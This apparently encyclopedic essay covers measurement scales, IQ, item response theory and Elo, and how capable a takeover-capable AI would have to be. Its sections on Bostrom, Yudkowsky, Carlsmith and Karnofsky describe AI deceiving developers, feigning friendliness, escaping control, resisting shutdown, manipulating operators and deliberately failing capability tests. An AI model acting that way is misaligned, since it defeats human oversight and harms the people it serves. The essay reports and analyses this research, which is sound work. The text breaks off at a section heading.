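# How Intelligent a Dangerous AI Would Have to Be, and Whether That Can Be Put on a Scale

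## What it means to put intelligence on a scale

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that it will be safe below some level of ability, useful at some level, or deadly above one. By "deadly" they often mean capable of a takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly gain control of the world against human wishes. One named level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Another is superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Some writers also require that superintelligence exceed humanity as a whole.

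These phrases leave open what the level measures. It could be a rank among people, the difficulty of the questions a system can answer, or its odds of beating an opponent. It could also describe capability, meaning what a system can do with the tools and effort it would have in actual use. The choice matters because different kinds of numbers support different conclusions. Psychologists have argued about this for most of a century, and much of what researchers now apply to AI comes from their work.

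### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a group of scientists whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years they still disagreed about what measurement is. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) responded with *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which introduced the usual vocabulary for describing different kinds of measurement. The kind depends on whether an observer can put the things being measured in order, compare the differences between them, or compare their ratios.

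The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. A mineral that scratches another gets the higher number. *From Ordinality to Quantity* notes that the difference between 7 and 8 is not the same as the difference between 3 and 4. Any other ten increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well. Stevens called such a scale ordinal.

Celsius temperature is an interval scale. The gap from 10 to 20 degrees equals the gap from 20 to 30, but the zero is a convention, so ratios of Celsius temperatures are not meaningful. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. The same two temperatures have a ratio of 1.36 in Fahrenheit (68 to 50) and about 1.04 in kelvin, which starts from a true zero. Length is a ratio scale. Its zero means no length, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches.

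Different claims about an AI's intelligence require different kinds of scale. For "smarter than any human", the scale only has to rank intelligence. "As far above the best scientists as they are above the average person" requires equal intervals, and "a thousand times smarter" also requires a true zero.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. Strictly speaking, he thought, nobody should compute a mean or a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread in a population) from ordinal data, but he tolerated the practice because it often led to fruitful results. Not all statisticians accept his scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software had revived it without addressing criticisms as old as the scheme.

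### How an IQ score is made

IQ stands for intelligence quotient. Testers originally divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Modern scores are instead based on how a person ranks against others.

The procedure appears in *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment*, which attributes the same method to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people and rank the raw scores within each age band. They turn each rank into a percentile, then find the point on a bell curve that has the same percentile. That point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, is z. The last step is arithmetic:

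IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose half of the sample gets fewer than 32 questions right. A score of 32 gives z = 0 and an IQ of 100. If a score of 40 is higher than 84 per cent of the sample's scores, z is 1 and the IQ is 115. If a score of 43 is higher than 97.7 per cent, z is 2 and the IQ is 130. In this invented example, going from an IQ of 100 to 115 takes eight more right answers, and going from 115 to 130 takes three.

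Test makers convert percentiles to normalised IQ scores because percentiles are awkward to calculate with; *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* warns that further computation on them may produce bias. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, distinguishes rescalings that keep the shape of the raw score distribution from those that force a chosen shape on it. Normalising is the second kind, so when test makers use this method, the bell curve of IQ comes from the scoring and would appear whatever the raw scores looked like. An IQ score also depends on which sample was used to set the scale, and when. Average performance on IQ tests rose through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition.

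A score built from ranks runs out when the people do. The bell curve fixes how many of the world's roughly 8 billion people should stand at or above each score:

| IQ | z | Share of people at or above | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
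| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

The top score anyone should expect to find is therefore about 195. The formula still produces scores above that, but there is nobody to compare them with. An IQ of 200 would be the top rank in a population almost ten times the size of today's. Actual tests run short of people for comparison at much lower scores, since a norming sample of 2,000 people should contain about one person above 149.

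Researchers disagree about whether equal gaps in IQ represent equal gaps in ability. Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, treats IQ as an interval scale, on which the difference in intelligence between 80 and 90 is the same as between 110 and 120. He is chief scientist of a firm that offers an IQ test, though his view has older support among psychologists. Stevens seems to have been unsure. A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, based on his 1959 work, lists "standard scores", which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

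There is no such dispute about ratios. Warne agrees that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70, because zero on the scale does not mark an absence of intelligence. The mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are also conventions. Psychologists also use T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On that scale, the same two people score about 77 and 30, so the ratio between their scores is about 2.6 instead of 2.

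### The general factor

An IQ test adds up results from different kinds of task, such as vocabulary, memory and puzzles with shapes. The sum is informative because people who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical variable, the general factor or g. In the simplest model, a person's score on test i is

score on test i = constant + λᵢ × g + remainder

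where λᵢ, the test's loading, expresses how strongly its scores go with g. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, and all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. One number per test can then reproduce, more or less, a whole table of correlations.

Most psychologists now place g at the top of a hierarchy. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises the leading version, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, in which g sits above broad abilities such as reasoning with unfamiliar material, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed. Dozens of narrow skills sit below those abilities. Nearly all major IQ tests follow this design.

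The general factor, or g, summarizes how people's scores on different mental tests correlate across a population. It describes differences between people and does not by itself identify a mechanism inside any one of them. Arm length and leg length also correlate across people, so a statistician could extract a factor of body size, though no organ produces size. If everyone in a population were identical, the tests would show no general factor, however able those people were. Finding g among humans therefore does not establish whether a similar factor exists among AI models, which are a different population.

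### Item response theory and Elo ratings

IQ places people relative to other people. Item response theory, a statistical model that testing organisations use widely, places people and questions on the same line. Each test-taker has an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty b, and the distance between them gives the chance of a right answer:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker with ability θ = 1 has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty b = 1. The chance rises to 73 per cent on an easier question with b = 0 and falls to 12 per cent on a hard one with b = 3. A common extension multiplies the difference between θ and b by a number specific to each question, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

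This makes the score independent of rank. Testers can extend the scale upwards by adding harder questions, provided that some test-takers get some of them right and others fail. A test-taker who answers everything correctly has no finite estimate, since the data fit any sufficiently high θ equally well. The zero is again arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so "twice the θ" has no meaning either.

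The model assumes that equal distances on the line are equal differences in the trait. *Variable Scale Types*, a chapter of the online textbook *Individual Psychometrics*, explains that the method can bring a total score close to an interval scale only if the trait itself has equal intervals. If the trait only has an order, the mathematics will still produce evenly spaced numbers. The chapter treats most psychological scales as close enough to interval, and calls this an act of faith.

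Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same curve with an opponent in place of a question. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1. Converted into the units of item response theory, 400 Elo points are about 2.3 steps of θ.

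Elo ratings can extend beyond the best human player because strong programs can play even stronger ones. Ratings that high depend on a long chain of comparisons. If A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, the formula predicts that A beats C at 100 to 1, but real results may differ. Errors build up as the chain lengthens, and because chess programs mostly play other programs, their ratings are only loosely linked to human ratings. An Elo rating also covers only one game under one set of rules.

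### Human scores applied to machines

A score on a test calibrated on people may mean something different when a machine gets it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Comparing the scores of two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same amount of a trait have the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. Nobody can assume this for people and language models (AI systems that learn from text to produce text). A person's high mark on one exam is evidence of other abilities because those abilities go together in people. But a developer can raise a model's average on a broad exam by training it further on legal questions, and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call that gain an increase in general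 intelligence. They accept such tests as a way to rank models but not as measurements of a human trait.

Another response keeps people as the yardstick and tries to repair it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human level" usually means the level of whichever humans were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose levels based on the share p of the whole world population that would succeed at a task:

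level = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in 100,000 at level 5. Romero and colleagues use 18 separate dimensions of ability and knowledge. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they gave language models the results of known groups and asked them to estimate the success rate for humanity as a whole.

Romero and colleagues checked the method on cases where the answer was known, by asking the models to infer a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on an international schools test, which is large for a calibration. The steps between levels were also unequal. Moving up one level in the volume of material a task involves reduced the estimated share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32. The factor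 was about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, where supposedly harder questions were scarcely harder. Romero and colleagues propose to correct for this with a separate base for each dimension. The scale would still have a ceiling, as IQ does, because at B = 10, one person in 8 billion corresponds to level 9.9.

### Definitions of AGI and uneven ability profiles

Definitions of AGI differ in which people they use for comparison and in how they combine abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychologists who had already defined it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, because it adapts human test batteries that follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It requires an AGI's abilities to be at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated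 adult's, and it combines the test results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent counts as AGI.

The systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 knew a great deal but had severe gaps elsewhere, above all in storing new long-term memories. An uneven ability profile like this, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, is often called jaggedness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, concludes that those systems do not meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

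When a system's abilities are uneven, its total score depends on the averaging rule. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has the same ordinary average as a system that scores 50 on both. The geometric mean, which here is the square root of the two scores' product, gives the uneven system 30 and the even one 50. A rule that counts only the weakest ability gives them 10 and 50. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calculates models' totals under a range of such rules, on the grounds that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning.

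Researchers can also score abilities separately instead of averaging them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten cognitive faculties. A system might fall below the human median on some faculties, exceed it on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Well under half of people would exceed the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 1,024, but it is larger because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others.

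### The main positions

Writers who try to say how capable a dangerous AI would have to be disagree about whether they need a scale. Some describe the danger by the feats an AI would have to be capable of, such as those needed to overpower its opponents. Others think AIs no more capable than skilled people would be enough if there were many of them running. Some extend human measures upwards and express the required level as an IQ or as a multiple of the differences between people. Theorists of computation have proposed mathematical measures that do not refer to people. Sceptics of all such rankings argue that machine intelligence has no single scale. AI laboratories mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed.

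## Danger described by what a system can do

Many of the best-known accounts of dangerous AI describe what the system could do, such as design better machines than people can or talk its way past the people guarding it, and give no number for its intelligence. The case for this approach is that harm comes from particular abilities. Someone who named a dangerous IQ would still have to explain which abilities came with it, and once those were listed, the IQ would add little.

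### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and much-quoted definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine told them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good did not mean this mainly as a warning.

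The definition needs only a ranking in each field, but it requires a machine to surpass people in more fields than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same explosion, and superiority in every other field could not start it without that ability.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence and "superpowers"

The usual definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all domains, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and keeps the breadth of Good's definition. Bostrom described three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, it does best on tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and it improves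 with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster or better at what humans already do.

The three forms suit different tasks, so Bostrom said they differ in "direct reach". He thought their "indirect reach" was the same, because each form could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. If he is right, the danger is not limited to any one form.

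Bostrom also ranked levels of ability, from the human baseline (a typical adult with modern tools and information) to parity with the combined intellectual ability of all humanity and, far above that, strong superintelligence. He gave no unit for the distances between them, although he treated intelligence as a quantity in the same chapter, where he wrote its growth rate as the effort applied to improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that he used three different conceptions of intelligence in the book, including the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks and a measurable quantity on a single dimension.

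His account of takeover depends less on that quantity, because he divides the abilities involved into six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide, explains how an AI could use each one. Intelligence amplification lets it improve itself. Strategizing lets it reach distant goals against opposition, and social manipulation lets it win support and helps it escape control. Hacking lets it steal hardware and money, technology research produces weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity pays for the rest. An AI might start with only one of these abilities. If it is good enough at AI research, for example, it could build its own social skills.

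In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers first build an AI that helps improve itself. It then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and acquires any superpowers it lacks. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it has to, and acts openly only at the end.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. If two opposing AI systems are equally good at hacking, neither has the hacking superpower, though either might have it if the other did not exist. Examining a system alone is therefore not enough to establish that it has a superpower.

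In the same chapter, Bostrom imagines an agent that has no rivals and is patient, alert to threats to its own survival and internally coordinated. He concludes that human intelligence would be enough for it to take over much of the accessible universe. On his view, an AI would need more than human ability mainly because others would resist it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed a premise behind the chapter, that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

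### Advanced agent properties

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, used "sufficiently advanced" for an AI that is smart enough for a particular safety problem to arise (*Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). His example is an AI that tries to stop people from switching it off. Developers need not worry about this until the AI knows that it has an off-switch and that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its other goals.

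The Arbital article *Advanced agent properties* extends this reasoning to a long list of properties. Yudkowsky contributed heavily to Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The first five properties in the table below do not depend on how capable humans are, while the other five compare the system with people.

| Property | What the system can do | Problem that begins |
|---|---|---|
| Big-picture strategic awareness | Represent facts such as that it runs on a computer and stops when someone switches the computer off | It can work out that shutdown would interfere with its goals |
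| Consequentialism | Choose actions by their expected results | It finds harmful intermediate steps that serve its goal, and gets around bans on particular steps |
| Modelling other agents | Predict that its programmers may get in its way | It has a reason to hide things from them |
| Gains beyond tested domains | Do much more than it could when developers checked it | Safety measures that worked in testing may fail |
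| Pivotal material capability | Build self-replicating infrastructure, or master biology or nanotechnology | It may gain a decisive advantage, whatever its other abilities |
| Cognitive uncontainability | Find options that people did not think of | People cannot list in advance everything they need to block |
| Realistic models of human psychology | Work out what its operators hope to see | It can show them that, or manipulate them |
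| Rapid gains | Improve faster than people can respond | Several safety problems may begin at once |
| Strongly superhuman ability | Far outperform people in an important field | It may win a conflict from a weak material position |
| Efficiency relative to civilisation | Avoid every mistake that people could predict | It can use any tactic that a person could think of |

Some dangers require more than one capability. Resisting shutdown, for example, starts to make sense for a system that has strategic awareness and also reasons from goals to actions across different fields. An AI that knows it has an off-switch but does not plan might do nothing about it, and one that plans only on a chessboard might never consider the switch.

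Banning an AI from one action rules out that plan but leaves the AI's reason for it in place. Suppose developers train an AI not to copy itself to other computers, but it still has a goal that more computing power would serve. If it searches widely for plans, it may settle on the next most useful one, such as persuading a company to rent it a data centre. Yudkowsky expects this problem to get worse as the search becomes more powerful.

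Arbital also lists feats that strongly superhuman ability might make possible, such as making enormous gains on the stock market within a month, starting from $1,000, or defeating the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Arbital compares these feats to a Go program beating the world's best player after giving that player two extra stones. The number of stones is a rough measure of superiority in Go, since stronger programs can give away more. Nobody has worked out a similar system of handicaps for conflicts in the world at large.

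Yudkowsky declines to give a necessary and sufficient definition of an advanced agent because a system can become dangerous in more than one way. It might be able to design self-replicating factories despite understanding people poorly, or manipulate governments despite having no engineering skill. A definition that required both abilities would exclude both systems. He also wants the term to stay informal so that arguments about the word "intelligence" do not distract from what a system is doing. He would not care, for example, whether a philosopher agreed to call a program intelligent if it was building a shell of solar collectors around the sun.

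A reader who commented on the page objected that Yudkowsky sometimes treats the important systems as extremely powerful and sometimes places most of the difficulty at intermediate levels, where AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The objection is reasonable, since several entries in the table describe modest abilities and others describe something close to superintelligence. Yudkowsky can reply that the entries mark where different problems start and were not meant to form a single scale. That answer works for planning safety research, but it doesn't help someone judge how far a given system is from being able to take over.

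### Pivotal acts and identical strawberries

Another approach is to choose one very demanding feat and ask whether a system could do it. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Since about 2021, researchers have used the term for actions that decisively improve humanity's chances, and "existential catastrophe" for their opposite. An advanced agent is then one with enough cognitive capacity to cause either. Researchers can therefore discuss the ability needed to cause a catastrophe by asking what it would take to prevent one.

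In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years of working time in a day. They might still fail to make AI safe, but the act would count as pivotal because they would be working much faster than everyone they were racing. *Pivotal act*, an entry in a separate wiki, gives a more drastic example of an AI that builds self-replicating nanosystems and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI.

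Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not meet Arbital's standard. Proving theorems might take extraordinary intelligence, but humanity would face the same danger afterwards. The standard measures effects on the world, so a system that would do very well on a test of reasoning can still score low.

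Arbital compares the future to a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. An action that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of drawing a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but would not be pivotal. The line between these cases is unclear, and Arbital lists a gene therapy that raises everyone to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 as borderline. *pivotal acts means something specific* records the objection that the term creates an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and pushes people towards heroic plans. The break is also a problem for measuring capability, because a system that could do nine-tenths of what a pivotal act requires would score the same as one that could do none of it.

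In Yudkowsky's deliberately smaller strawberry task, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells though not of molecules, and then do nothing else. Making the copy is meant to require technology far beyond what people have now. If the AI produces a strawberry and not something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it, and if it then stops, they have also shown that it accepts limits. Supporters of the task argue that it is about as hard as the pivotal acts they consider most promising. Others have proposed testing whether a robot can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but that would take much less ability, and people could easily supervise it.

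Some AI safety writers doubt that it makes sense to combine these demands in one task. An AI that cared about human life might refuse to stop after copying the strawberry, since nearly two people die every second. Others suggest that a system might be able to copy the strawberry through an enormous amount of ordinary trial and error. If so, success would be weaker evidence of great intelligence, because it would depend on having plenty of time and laboratory space. Any measure based on results has this problem, because a system can often make up for less skill with more resources.

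### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for a description broad enough to include any system worth worrying about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military, business or political strategy.
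- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

The first condition does not require AGI. A system could meet it with a few strong abilities and large gaps elsewhere, and it could consist of many smaller systems working together. The second condition is also fairly easy to meet. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request without using the plan to choose its own actions.

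AlphaGo fails the third condition because it models only the Go board. A strategically aware planner would have to answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would have to use that knowledge when it planned. Language models can now discuss both questions fluently, so the harder part of the test is finding out whether the knowledge guides what they do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also discusses a narrower claim that researchers can investigate more directly, that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

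Carlsmith admitted that the standard is imprecise, and that the tasks that bring power change as technology and society change. He deliberately included some systems that might not be very threatening, so his conditions are closer to necessary than sufficient. He had yet to hear of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists. Among more precise thresholds, he favoured the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thought the danger could begin before that.

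### Two thousand skills

Carlsmith accepts the common criticism of rankings that intelligence has many dimensions, but he does not think this prevents comparison. The quality of a house also has many dimensions, he points out, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If one person composes better music and his sister writes better novels, they write, it may be hard to decide who is smarter. But if she is better at two thousand things and he is better at one, it would be silly to call them equals. They conclude that nobody needs to assign exact intelligence levels to ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies. It is enough to see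 that AIs are improving at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass people at skills of great practical importance.

If an overall score is a weighted sum of skills, and the siblings differ by the same amount on every skill, the brother scores higher only if his one skill has more weight than the other two thousand combined, or over two thousand times their average weight. The sister scores higher under most weightings, so people can rank the two without agreeing on the exact weights.

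The result depends on how people count skills. Someone who counted two thousand kinds of sum as separate skills could conclude that a pocket calculator is more capable than a person. A single missing skill can also outweigh many others. An AI that was better than people at two thousand things might still fail to take over because it could not keep a plan secret. The argument is good support for the claim that AI could become generally more capable than people, but it is much less useful for identifying the point at which a takeover becomes possible.

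### Smarter than a person or smarter than humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because people use it for too many things. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page of the supplement, they define smarter-than-human AI as AI that has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. Such an AI may be only slightly better, and the best humans may still outperform it at a few tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligent AI as AI so far beyond human intelligence that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain.

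The book's takeover story begins with an AI that is smarter than humans but not yet superintelligent. The authors call superintelligence, as they define it, "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. They therefore think a lower level could be enough, but they do not say how much lower.

Other writers have recently argued over whether an AI that surpasses every individual counts as superintelligent. A stricter standard requires it to surpass humanity as a whole. Carlsmith finds this standard unclear, partly because what civilisation can do changes over time. One proposal lets people use "superintelligence" loosely and adopts "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is vastly smarter than all of humanity. The proposal's supporters worry that such a system could outplan everyone and would take any small flaw in its goals to an extreme.

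The main objection to the new term is that whether an AI could overwhelm people depends partly on how well they have prepared. A system no smarter than humanity as a whole could defeat a badly defended world but might lose to a well-prepared one. Some critics prefer "takeover-capable AI", which names the outcome directly. They also distinguish an AI that nobody could control from one that could build such an AI if it had enough computing power. Developers might contain the second kind by limiting its resources, but that might do little against the first. Some of the disagreement is about whether to judge systems individually or together, which matters if the danger comes from many copies of systems that are each no more capable than a person.

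### Strategic ability on its own

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes dropping most of the list and watching only the skills that would make an agent strategically superhuman, meaning better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. Outstanding chief executives, military officers and political leaders have these skills, which include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and making plans that last for years and adapt as circumstances change.

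The proposal leaves out other abilities because a good strategist can buy them. An AI that cannot solve a Rubik's cube with its own hardware can pay someone who can. On this view, AGI is the wrong milestone because a system could be dangerous while failing at many things that definitions of AGI require. The proposal also includes a prediction that existential risk from AI will come no earlier than strategically human-level agents, and probably soon after them.

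In a discussion below the proposal, one critic pointed out that AI tools would also make people better strategists, so the standard would keep moving and AI might never pass it, however powerful it became. The proposal's author accepted that this was possible but did not rely on it, because AI systems could copy many of the methods people adopt. Another critic imagined a small agent on a laptop with hardly any money. The author replied that this agent would not qualify, because strategic ability in this sense includes the means to act, so even an AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic ability.

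That reply preserves the definition, but it means two copies of the same program could fall on opposite sides of the line because only one has a bank account. A test of the program would have to assume some level of resources, and the result would hold only for that level. The proposal's author concedes that the concept is as vague as other milestones, but considers it closer to the central problem.

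It also conflicts with Yudkowsky's list, where mastery of nanotechnology can be enough regardless of a system's other abilities. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) suggests that an AI might become good at engineering before strategy. If taking over requires strategy, such an AI might try, fail, and alert people to the danger. If engineering is enough, anyone who tracked only strategy would miss the dangerous system. One reader of Lee's post thought that AI would soon outpace people in every domain anyway, which would make the order less important. Whether AI abilities improve together is an empirical question, and a list of abilities cannot answer it.

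### Whether a list of abilities gives advance warning

A list of abilities can help before a disaster if some of the abilities are necessary for causing one. On Carlsmith's account, a system that cannot plan, or that has no idea what power over people would allow it to do, does not pose the kind of danger he describes. Researchers can test for such abilities separately, in safe conditions, and a clear failure is reassuring. A success is harder to interpret, because Carlsmith chose his three conditions to include weak systems as well as strong ones. A system that meets all three may still be far from able to defeat humanity.

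Sufficient conditions, by contrast, are met too late to give warning. If a system melted the world's GPUs, observers would be sure of its ability, but only after it had used it. The strawberry task is safer in principle, but an AI that could pass it would already have the technology that makes it frightening. These lists also don't divide the wide range of ability between the necessary and sufficient conditions into steps. An observer can see that a system has gained another ability without learning whether the remaining ones are a month or ten years away.

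Yudkowsky uses Arbital's list of properties to decide what to prepare for, which doesn't require knowing when the preparation will be needed. Arbital states that the properties are not meant as signs of when society should start thinking about a problem, because developers may need to have solved the problem by the time an AI first acquires the property.

Deception makes late items especially hard to test. An AI that understands its operators well enough to work out what they hope to see can show it to them. If it also understands that people would restrict a dangerous system, it has a reason to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Tests for planning and strategic awareness are therefore most trustworthy while systems are weak, and failing a test is less reliable evidence of inability once a system could fail on purpose.

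Without steps between the items, even experts rely on overall impressions. In mid-2025 Yudkowsky and Soares judged that ChatGPT felt "generally dumber in some deep sense than a human", while granting that some people would disagree. They placed the world roughly halfway between a time when AIs were clearly less intelligent than people and a time when the comparison depends on the task. They cite chess as the precedent. Nobody can name the day when programs began to play at a human level, but it had passed by the time they could decisively beat the world champion.

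## The view that human-level systems in large numbers are enough

Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A developer that had just trained the first AI as capable as a skilled person could therefore run a huge number of copies on the same machines. Some writers conclude that AI could defeat humanity even if no single copy were smarter than a capable human.

### Karnofsky's calculation

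Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He took the usual arguments about superintelligence seriously but thought the danger did not depend on them. He imagined AI that could do more or less any intellectual task a person could do from a computer at home.

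His numbers come from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. As Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains in a guide to the report, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford that much. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive fairly early, around 2036, and chose two figures to match:

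- Training takes 10^30 FLOP. This is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and about the 30th percentile of one of her estimates of what training would require.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of her central estimate.

The rest is division:

copy-years = training computation / (running computation per second × seconds in a year)

copy-years = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

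The computation used for training could thus run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. According to Karnofsky, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the size of the United States armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The answer depends only on the ratio between the two inputs, and other reasonable inputs change the answer a great deal. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, estimates that running an AI on the hardest tasks takes 10^24 FLOP a year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction.

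| Assumptions | Training (FLOP) | One copy for a year (FLOP) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 3.15 × 10^21 | 320 million |
| Cotra's central running cost, 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^30 | 3.15 × 10^22 | 32 million |
| GATE's central running cost | 10^30 | 10^24 | 1 million |
| Karnofsky's running cost, a hundredth of the training | 10^28 | 3.15 × 10^21 | 3.2 million |
| GATE's running cost, a hundredth of the training | 10^28 | 10^24 | 10,000 |

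The harder an AI is to train, the more copies its developer could run afterwards, because training it requires more hardware. Karnofsky therefore said that Cotra's central assumptions, under which training takes much more computing power, would strengthen his point. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. If the developer's chips took a year to train the system, they could run 320 million copies at once. Finishing the same training in three months would require four times as many chips, which could run four times as many copies.

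### Which inputs have dated

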